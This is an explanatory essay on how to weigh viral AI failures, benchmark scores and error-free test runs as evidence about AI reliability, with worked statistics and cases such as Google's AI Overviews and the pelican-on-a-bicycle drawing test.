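# Anecdotes and benchmarks as evidence about AI reliability

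## Anecdotes, benchmarks and what people mean by reliability

In public arguments about how far to trust artificial intelligence (AI), people tend to cite two kinds of evidence, single striking errors and scores on standard tests. Most of these arguments are about large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents, which act in other software on a person's behalf, for example by refunding a flight.

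In a typical exchange, someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot making a mistake no child would make and adds that nobody should let such a thing near a hospital. Someone else replies that the same model scored 95% on a professional exam, and the first person posts another screenshot. Neither has answered the other. Each screenshot shows one occasion and the score is an average over a set of exam questions, but the decision about the hospital depends on how often the model makes mistakes in hospital work, and how serious they are, compared with whoever does that work now.

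### The terms

An *anecdote* is a report of one or a few cases that someone found worth telling, such as a neighbour's story about a new dishwasher that flooded the kitchen. A *viral failure* is an anecdote about an AI error, shared widely online, such as a screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the letters in a short word.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that the scores of different AI systems can be compared. The written driving test works similarly, with similar questions and one pass mark for everybody. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay on the limits of language models, gives the example of GSM-8K, a collection of more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems.

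*Capability* is what a system can do at least some of the time. A weekend golfer who has once holed a forty-foot putt is capable of it. *Reliability* is how dependably a system does a task across repeated runs, small changes and real conditions, and how bad its failures are. People mean something like this when they praise a car that starts every morning, even in January, and whose brakes have never failed.

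In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when someone runs the same task again, and robust if it copes when the wording changes or a tool breaks down. It is predictable if its stated confidence matches its record, so that a user knows when to check. Safety, which they deliberately define narrowly, is about how much damage its failures do. All four are separate from capability. For example, their measure of consistent outcomes gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time and none to an agent that solves it on every other attempt. When they tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, they found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

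The last three terms concern where cases come from. The *denominator* is the number of uses or attempts from which the reported cases come. Three complaints about a bakery suggest a more common problem if it sold forty loaves that week than if it sold forty thousand. The *base rate* is how often an event happens across all uses, before anyone picks out a case, such as the share of all trains that run late. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because a process linked to the outcome filters the cases or scores that people see. Restaurant reviews have it because diners who loved or hated the meal write most of them. Screenshots have it for the same reason, and so do the scores in a launch announcement, because the developer picks which tests to mention.

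### Four claims and one screenshot

People who cite a screenshot or a benchmark score may be making any of four claims, and they often switch between them within a sentence.

- A *possibility claim* is that a system can succeed, or can fail, at something.
- A *rate claim* is about how often it succeeds or fails in a stated population of uses.
- A *comparison claim* is that it is better or worse than a person or another system at the same work.
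- An *explanation claim* is about why it fails, for example that it does not reason.

In a hypothetical case, a dental practice lets a chatbot handle its bookings, and the chatbot confirms a patient's check-up for 31 April, a date that doesn't exist. The patient posts a screenshot.

If the screenshot is genuine, it shows that this assistant can confirm a date that does not exist, and that a vendor who promised it never would was wrong. One case is enough to prove this, so it is a mistake to dismiss evidence just because it is anecdotal.

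The screenshot is very weak evidence of how often the assistant makes mistakes. The patient posted the exchange because it was absurd, while patients whose bookings went through had nothing to post. The screenshot also doesn't show how many bookings the assistant handled. One impossible date in forty bookings would be an error rate of 2.5%, a poor record for a receptionist. One in four million would be negligible, but nobody knows how many other impossible dates went unposted. How much the screenshot should change anyone's estimate of the error rate depends on how the case came to light.

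To show that the chatbot is worse than the receptionist it replaced, someone would also need the receptionist's error rate. Receptionists write down wrong days too, but people rarely post those mistakes. Someone would have to count both sets of errors over the same kind of bookings and then weigh how serious they are, which might give an unexpected result. An appointment on 31 April is absurd but easy to catch, while a plausible but wrong Tuesday gets no attention online and brings a patient in when the office is closed.

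The caption under the screenshot is likely to be an explanation claim, such as "it has no idea what a date is." That claim is justified only if the error comes from the model and not from the calendar software behind it, recurs with other months and wordings, and is of a kind that nothing with a grasp of dates would ever make. The screenshot can't establish any of these premises.

That last premise is the contentious one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) examines it through adversarial examples, which are pictures that researchers alter in ways people cannot see but that cause image-recognition programs to give absurd labels. Some critics took these errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real about the objects. Later experiments cited in the paper found that the programs were responding consistently to features that are in the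 data but that people miss. People are also fooled by optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that they lack general intelligence.

The analogy does show that one bizarre error isn't enough to conclude that the booking assistant has "no understanding". But it gives no reason to think that the assistant understands dates. It is also less reassuring in everyday use than in philosophy, because people have had a long time to learn which illusions fool them, while a dental practice has had no such time with its chatbot. A critic who varied the month and the wording a few hundred times and found a pattern in the errors would have a much better case than whoever wrote the caption.

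### The same four claims and a 95% score

Suppose the vendor now replies that the model behind the assistant scored 95% on a benchmark of 1,000 scheduling questions.

The vendor's score of 95% on 1,000 questions is evidence both that the model can answer such questions and that it can get them wrong. The score implies fifty errors, which show that the model can fail much as fifty screenshots of wrong answers would.

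The score is far better evidence about a rate than the patient's picture, because it has a denominator. But it covers only those 1,000 questions, under that scoring rule. Patients type half-sentences, change their minds and ask about two children at once. Concluding that the model will get 95% of bookings right therefore requires evidence that the questions resemble the bookings. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The model may fail the same fifty questions every time, perhaps all of them about the ends of months, or it may fail any question about one time in twenty. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two cases, or a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. The pattern of errors matters a good deal to the practice, because it could have a person check every booking near the end of a month but has no similar remedy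 for errors that turn up anywhere.

Fair comparisons require both parties to take the same test under the same conditions, and published comparisons do not always meet that standard. In the 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan examined OpenAI's launch post for its model GPT-4o. The post reported that the model scored 88.7% on a large multiple-choice exam and compared this with rival models' scores. GPT-4o had worked through the questions step by step before answering, and the rivals had not. Under the rivals' conditions, it scored 87.2%. The caption disclosed GPT-4o's method but not that the other models hadn't used it. Comparisons with people have a further problem. The Yale Review essay notes that exams for humans assume the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A passing score may therefore predict much less about a model than about a trainee lawyer.

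Explanation claims can also flatter a model, as in "the model understands scheduling" or "the model reasons". Reuel's *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* gives a real example. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it listed a score of 87% under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. The test was GPQA, 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. From the same score, one reader might conclude that the model has graduate-level reasoning, another that it can write a research paper, and a third that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel considers the conclusion about reasoning much too broad, since the test covers only three subjects and a model can pick the right option without reasoning its way to it.

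Even perfect accuracy would not show how a model reaches its answers. The Yale Review essay describes a neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a test's validity depends on the claim its score is used to support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers based on that work, suggests questions to ask about any announcement: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The brief aims these questions at companies, but they work just as well on the patient with the screenshot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are similarly even-handed about explanatory claims. They accept neither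 one bizarre failure as evidence against general intelligence nor an IQ score as evidence for it.

### Why both sides keep finding material

These confusions matter more because a language model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at related tasks. People are used to inferring broad competence from a narrow display of it, and with other people this often works. Somebody who passes a hard mathematics exam, for example, can be expected to do simple sums. Researchers call the unevenness of AI's abilities "jagged intelligence", and Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reports their view that AI is far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others.

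The successes are now very large. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude. According to Williams (2026), it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Williams's article, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, credits the mathematician in its title, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the AI. Anyone who cites the proof as a showcase has to decide whether it shows what a model can do or what an expert can do with a model.

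Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the solutions extraordinarily impressive but doubted that the models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he argued, they were fast enough that they would have produced many more results. He expected this assessment to become outdated quickly.

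The other camp gets new material just as steadily. In August 2026 a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Найкращі моделі ШІ провалюють завдання для першокласників* ("The best AI models fail tasks for first-graders", 2026), cited figures from Stanford's AI Index 2026 showing that models scored close to 100% on a demanding programming benchmark but read the time correctly from a clock with hands in about half of all attempts. Newer models may read clocks better. A month later Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, observed that models still make basic blunders despite their advances, and trained a language model from scratch on a sliding-tile puzzle to show how such gaps arise.

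Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), a global study in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries, and another Claude-based program sorted their answers. Unreliability, which covered invented facts, false citations and the work of checking, came up in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Respondents could raise several worries and raised 2.3 on average, so the 26.7% may include people whose main worry was something else.

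The sample also has a selection effect. Everyone in it was an active Claude user who accepted an invitation, which leaves out people who gave up on chatbots because of the errors and people who never tried one. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at about the same time, the most common fear was job loss, at 64%. The two studies worded their questions differently, so the contrast is only suggestive, but "the concern named most often" applies to Claude users who took the interview, not to the public at large.

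In the interviews, about 37% of respondents also said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and about four in five of those described experiencing it themselves. Anthropic did not count reading about it in the news, so most of this worry came from people's own use rather than from viral failures. Nearly half of the lawyers in the sample had encountered unreliability first-hand, but lawyers also reported more often than any other profession that AI had already helped them make better decisions.

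## What one failure or a run of successes can show

If a vendor promises that a chatbot never invents sources, one invented court case proves the promise false, just as one impossible date did for the booking assistant. Likewise, one verified proof refuted the sceptics' claim that language models could not contribute to new mathematics, however many sums the models still got wrong.

One counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, but it doesn't show how often it happens. The person who made the claim can usually replace "never" with "rarely". A vendor can say that the product hardly ever invents sources, or a sceptic that models rarely produce anything new. One failure is consistent with a system that fails once in its lifetime and with one that fails every morning.

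Collecting more cases of failure reveals little about the failure rate unless the total number of cases is known. *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), an essay on media bias, opens with a long list of crimes and misconduct by real cardiologists, then says that the profession was picked more or less at random, with no evidence that its members are worse than anybody else. In a population of over a billion, one robber per thousand people would supply a million true stories about robbers, without showing that this population robs more than others. The essay also applies this reasoning to police in the United States. Readers who judge the rate of police violence by the number of stories they have heard should cut their estimate tenfold if there are ten times as many officers as they thought. Stories about chatbot errors are hard to interpret for the same reason, since few people know how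 many answers a chatbot gives in a day.

### The same error, found in two ways

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the odds someone held before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

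Suppose a system gives 10 million answers a day, and its rate of absurd errors is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, which means either 10,000 or 100 absurd answers a day. Suppose each person who gets one has a 1 in 20 chance of posting a screenshot. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one screenshot that day is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At the higher rate it is practically 100%. The likelihood ratio of "a screenshot appeared today" is therefore about 1.006, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should raise their probability of the higher rate from 50% to 50.1%.

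Now suppose an auditor draws one of the day's answers at random and it turns out to be absurd. It might even be word for word the same as the one in the screenshot. The probability of drawing an absurd answer is 1 in 1,000 at the higher rate and 1 in 100,000 at the lower, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The person who began at even odds should now be about 99% sure of the higher rate.

With 10 million answers a day, even very rare errors happen daily. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* quotes the general principle, the "law of truly large numbers", with an example: a coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day will happen about 250 times a day in a population of 250 million.

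The ratio does depend on how often errors become public. If only one absurd answer in 10,000 attracted attention, there would be a viral screenshot on about 63% of days at the higher rate and about 1% of days at the lower. A screenshot on a day chosen in advance would then be strong evidence for the higher rate. But people notice a screenshot whenever it appears, and over a year even the lower rate would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one, which brings the ratio back close to 1. Counting the screenshots would be more informative if anyone knew what share of errors people post.

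A first-time user who gets an absurd answer is in much the same position as the auditor. The error is strong evidence for that user but almost none for the thousands who see the post, so the user and those readers can reasonably disagree about what it means. The user's evidence still covers only the kinds of questions that user asks.

A correct answer drawn at random is very weak evidence for the lower failure rate, because a correct answer is likely at either rate. Cancelling out the auditor's one failure would take about 4,650 correct answers in a row, all drawn at random.

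### One prompt and all uses

A reader who doubts a screenshot can enter the same prompt several times, since chatbots usually vary their answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If the error appears in 18 of 20 attempts, the reader can estimate the failure rate on that prompt, which is probably near 90%.

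The failure rate over all uses is the average failure probability across prompts, weighted by how often people use each one. If the prompt in the screenshot fails nine times in ten but makes up one in a million uses, it accounts for about one failure per million uses. If requests to summarise an email fail only once in 1,000 but make up a tenth of all uses, they account for 100 failures per million, though hardly anyone would post one.

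Repeating a prompt 20 times without seeing the error doesn't show that a screenshot of the error is fake. If the prompt produces the error 10% of the time, there is about a 12% chance of not seeing it in 20 attempts. The company may also have changed the model since the screenshot was taken.

A failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen every day once enough people use the system. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If *n* queries have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If each probability is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while 10 million queries in a day would produce about ten bad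 outputs.

Companies' own figures can be unclear about which rate they describe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and reported that four of them (1.2%) had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those responses were bad. Users receive individual responses, so the missing figure would be closer to what they experience.

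### When one case is strong evidence

Medicine has had to deal with this problem for much longer, because the first sign that a drug is harmful is often a doctor's report about one patient. Doctors generally treat such reports as weak evidence. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some of them nevertheless settle whether the drug caused the harm, and compare the four types they identify to crime scenes:

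- Doctors find the drug itself in the injury, for example in a kidney stone made almost entirely of the diuretic triamterene. This is a suspect caught red-handed.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when aspirin held in the mouth causes an ulcer. Here somebody saw the crime.
- A test reproduces the harm. Doctors can apply a drug and light to a patch of skin, with drug-free and unlit patches for comparison. This recreates the crime and rules out other suspects.
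- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product. The suspect's DNA is all over the scene.

In each type the mechanism is visible or somebody can reproduce the effect, and an AI failure can meet the same standard. If the dental practice's log shows that the calendar software offered 30 April and the model wrote "31 April", that one case establishes where the error arose. Aronson and Hauben also warn that a suspected drug may be an innocent bystander. A stone that contains only a little triamterene may have formed for another reason before the drug settled on it. Likewise, the model may have passed on an impossible date from the calendar.

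Even a definitive case leaves the rate open. Aronson and Hauben say that independent data would still be necessary to quantify the risk.

Single successes can be convincing too. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blows into the child's mouth while the other nostril is held shut. The bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed there for 720 ten-second periods. If we count half a success in those two hours to avoid dividing by zero, the removal rate with the technique was 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720), or 1,440, times the rate without it.

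Glasziou and colleagues thought this figure was probably too high, because people report successes more often than failures. The one case series they found had 15 successes in 19 children. A reader of the anecdote could correctly conclude that the technique works, but not that it always works, since it failed in about one child in five.

They suggest believing such an effect when chance would produce it less than 1% of the time and the ratio between the rates is above 10. They admit that this threshold is a judgment. They contrast the bead, which would not have come out by itself, with asthma and migraine, which come and go on their own, so one recovery after treatment means little. Weaker effects have misled doctors badly, as with hormone replacement therapy, where the non-randomised evidence showed a ratio of only about 2.

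A language model's result has to be judged against how much its answers vary from one run to the next. If a model answers a question correctly 100 times out of 100, then gets it wrong 95 times out of 100 after somebody adds an irrelevant sentence, the sentence is clearly responsible. If the model got the original question right only six times in ten, one wrong answer after the change is weak evidence that the sentence caused it, because the model had a 40% chance of getting it wrong anyway. Successes can be checked the same way. A model could guess the right answer to one multiple-choice question with four options, but it could not produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by luck.

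Severity can also justify acting on one case. It doesn't make the failure rate any better known, but even a very low rate may be unacceptable if the failures are severe. If a system were used 10 million times a day and one use in a million led to a death, ten people would die every day. Drug regulators have often acted on this basis. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, case reports formed part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals it covers, which date from 1953 to 2013. Reliance on anecdotes has declined, and since 2000 they have been the main source of evidence in 35% of withdrawals.

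That record is a reason to take severe cases seriously, but it doesn't prove that the decisions were right. The list includes only drugs that regulators withdrew, so it can't show how many alarming reports did not lead to a withdrawal. Withdrawing a drug can also harm patients if they go back to a worse treatment.

### What a clean record leaves open

Now suppose that the dental practice's assistant has made 500 bookings without an error. It could still be unsafe, and there is a simple way to calculate how high its error rate could be.

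Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an upper limit, take the rate at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

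*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The *rule of three* gives a 95% upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the failure rate after 500 bookings without an error. A true rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 failures in a million uses, yet one practice in twenty would still get through its first 500 bookings without an error.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 uses gets this far |
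|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically nil |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming death rates of zero for keyhole operations. They credited it to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

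Some AI developers already report clean runs this way. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain English into a formal language for engineering designs and revises each result until it passes an automatic check. All 604 test cases ended with no errors in that check. The paper reports a failure rate below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence, for cases like those tested, but not for arbitrary inputs. Stricter limits need far longer runs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes letting software process documents unattended only if the upper limit on the rate of each critical kind of error is below a maximum set by the owner. For a maximum of 1 in 1,000, that takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error.

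Treating the upper limit as an estimate of the failure rate causes its own mistakes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose an assistant works in five steps, and each step has passed all 500 of its own trials. Each step's 95% limit is about 0.6%, and adding the five limits gives 3%. But if every step failed at its limit, five clean tests would be much less likely than one, so the proper 95% limit on the sum of the five rates is still about 0.6%.

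Comparing one system's upper limit with another's observed failure rate can also mislead. A new system with no failures in 100 trials has an upper limit of 3%. If the old one failed twice in 100, its observed rate is 2%, so the system with fewer failures looks worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already know about the risk, then using the whole range of plausible rates instead of only its upper end. This makes sense when there is good earlier evidence, for example from a similar system. When a vendor and a critic start from very different assumptions, the rule of three at least gives both the same upper limit.

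A single failure is more informative when the number of trials is known, and it can even be reassuring. Kaur compares a given rate of harmful answers with a rate half as high, using a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used public set. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a test with no harmful answers favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and one harmful answer favours the higher rate by about 1.5. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no harmful answers favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One harmful answer still favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five.

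When failures are rare, as fatal car crashes are, the rule of three requires a very long run without one. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock reached with the exact formula. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, though driverless fleets have since gone much further.

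The same kind of record must be much longer to settle some questions than others. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate. Showing that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate are safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles.

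*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the bell curve. It also matters little for a 20% improvement, because there would be dozens of deaths over billions of miles. It matters more for cars that are far safer than human drivers, because those cars would have very few fatal crashes to count.

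### Independent trials and the same conditions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that nobody selected the run because it had no failures.

Selection is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose an assistant gets one answer in 100 wrong, and a million people each ask it 500 questions. About 6,600 of them will never get a wrong answer. Their testimonials would be honest but no better as evidence than the screenshots. A vendor can produce the same effect by running many tests and publishing the best result, as can happen with benchmark scores. If the true failure rate is 0.6%, a vendor who runs 20 separate tests of 500 bookings each has a 64% chance of getting at least one test with no failures.

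Trials are not independent if they resemble one another too closely. Test writers often produce hundreds of questions by varying a few templates, and a model that can handle one version will probably handle the others. A standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 500 questions count as about 147 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur describes the correction as a rough approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean run more likely to happen by luck.

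Differences between test conditions and real use can mislead more than a small number of trials, because running more trials doesn't correct for them. If an assistant makes errors only when parents book for two children, a test that includes no such parents will show no errors, however long it runs. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this comparison doesn't show how well the tests resemble the deliberate attacks their designers had in mind.

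If testers know how the test differs from real use, they can correct for the difference. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give more weight to kinds of task that are more common in real use than in the test, and less weight to those that are less common. This can't work for kinds of task that the testers never tried.

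Their main question, though, is how long a developer should keep testing before the next use is unlikely to bring a new kind of failure. They focus on new failures because a developer can often fix a known problem or prepare for it. Their method also lets the developer check the results after every trial and stop at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary 95% limit.

The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. An AI judge examined the 1,033 least successful sessions, and the researchers sorted the failures it found into 538 kinds, so the average kind appeared in fewer than two sessions. In simulations that drew at random from these sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next one was below 10%. Even this modest assurance takes so much testing because there are many rare kinds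 of failure.

Even this guarantee requires that the system and the mix of tasks stay the same, apart from differences the testers know about. Li and colleagues explain that if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials would carry no information about the next. A vendor who replaces the model behind the booking assistant creates a milder version of this problem. The old model made the 500 clean bookings, and they count in favour of the new one only as far as there is evidence that the two behave alike.

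## Viral failures and showcase successes

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of answers that recommended putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google replied that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, and that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before that screenshot spread.

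Even the genuine screenshots were very weak evidence of how often the system passed on a joke as advice, because an error has to pass several filters before anyone argues about it.

Many errors are found because someone looked for them. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship that doesn't exist. A day later, Google ranked him first too. Because Germain created the false page himself, this one case is good evidence that such a page can get into an AI Overview. A Google spokesperson answered that most such examples are searches people wouldn't actually do, which concerns how often such errors occur but doesn't refute Germain's point that they can happen.

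To go viral, an error also has to be worth sharing. When the Times had AI Overviews tested, one answer said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Few readers would notice that error, let alone post a screenshot of it, although someone is more likely to copy a wrong date into a school essay than to follow advice to eat rocks.

### The pelican on the bicycle

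A famous failure may also disappear because the company trained its next model on the prompt that everybody tries. A good answer to that prompt would then be no evidence of how reliable the model's other answers are.

The best-known test that AI companies are suspected of training for comes from the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. For years, Willison has asked every major new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written in code. Readers kept asking how Willison knew that the companies weren't training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that the companies would get caught if a model drew a superb pelican on a bicycle but a terrible otter on a skateboard.

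In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) carried out that check in July 2026. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and gave each prompt three times to each of seven models from different companies. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the resulting 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two went together.

Pelicans came sixth out of eight animals, bicycles fifth out of six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd out of 48 combinations. Because a pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw, Castillo also estimated how much better each company's model drew one than its other pictures would predict, after adjusting for the difficulty of each combination. He ran 21 such tests, covering pelicans, bicycles and the pair for each company. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about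 one in 21 tests would pass by chance.

This is decent evidence against blatant cheating but weak evidence against mild cheating, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale, and a smaller boost could go unnoticed. The adjusted comparison also measures each company against the average of all seven, so it would not detect training for the pelican if all seven had done it to the same degree. The poor raw rankings are the only evidence against that possibility. The experiment cost about $80 and relied on a single AI judge, whose consistency Castillo did not check.

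The experiment also could not detect whether a company had trained its model to draw better in code generally, which Castillo notes that Google does openly. Such an improvement would count as real progress to someone who wants drawings in code, but it would mislead anyone who took the pelican as a sign of general intelligence.

Willison (2026) praised the study as far more diligent than his own spot checks. The same design can be used to test any viral failure that disappears in a new model. If the model handles the famous prompt but fails on close variants, the company probably fixed only that prompt.

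### A percentage for AI Overviews

In April 2026, the Times published measurements of the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews by Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi had entered questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, into Google's search box. AI Overviews answered 85% of them correctly in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

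Unlike the screenshots, these figures are based on a known number of answers, though a smaller number than most readers would assume. The Times reported 4,326 searches in each round. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 answers, because it excluded questions for which no overview appeared or the exact passages cited could not be found. Chance error on 1,609 answers is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether Google does equally well on the excluded questions.

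The headlines mostly reported the total number of wrong answers. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so the Times concluded that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. TechSpot calculated more than 57 million an hour, which is 10% of all searches. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, calculated about 225 billion a year, or 26 million an hour. That is half of what a 9% error rate on 5 trillion searches would give, so it would be right if overviews appeared on half of all searches. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) notes that the hourly totals are hard to determine.

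The hourly figure adds no information about accuracy to the 91%, since even one wrong answer in 1,000 searches would produce more than half a million an hour. A total like this helps someone compare the overall harm from search with the harm from something else, but a person deciding whether to trust the next answer needs the percentage.

That person also needs the percentage for the right questions, and Google had a fair complaint about this. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The first objection matters little. Webb points out that Gemini models' scores differ by at most about three points between SimpleQA and the version Google prefers, which has been checked and has about a quarter of the questions. The second objection is much stronger, and Webb's comparison doesn't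 address it. Webb describes SimpleQA's questions as challenging, and most searches are probably easier. Some, such as those about this morning's news, are harder in ways that SimpleQA can't measure. The Star's article opens with a Toronto data analyst who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a headline about it.

The 9% figure is a reasonable estimate for hard factual questions with short answers, but it is less reliable for searches in general. It also doesn't show that AI Overviews made search worse, because, as The Decoder notes, the study did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search, so looking things up does help the model.

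Oumi's less noticed but possibly more useful finding was that only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Another 52% had the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. Readers who follow the links, as Google's small print advises, will therefore often be unable to confirm a correct answer.

The Times added that the share of correct answers with this fault had risen from 37% to 56% between the two models. Webb gives the same figures as shares of all answers to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both models, which would make the shares of correct answers about 42% and 60%. The rise is large either way. On those questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of only about eight answers.

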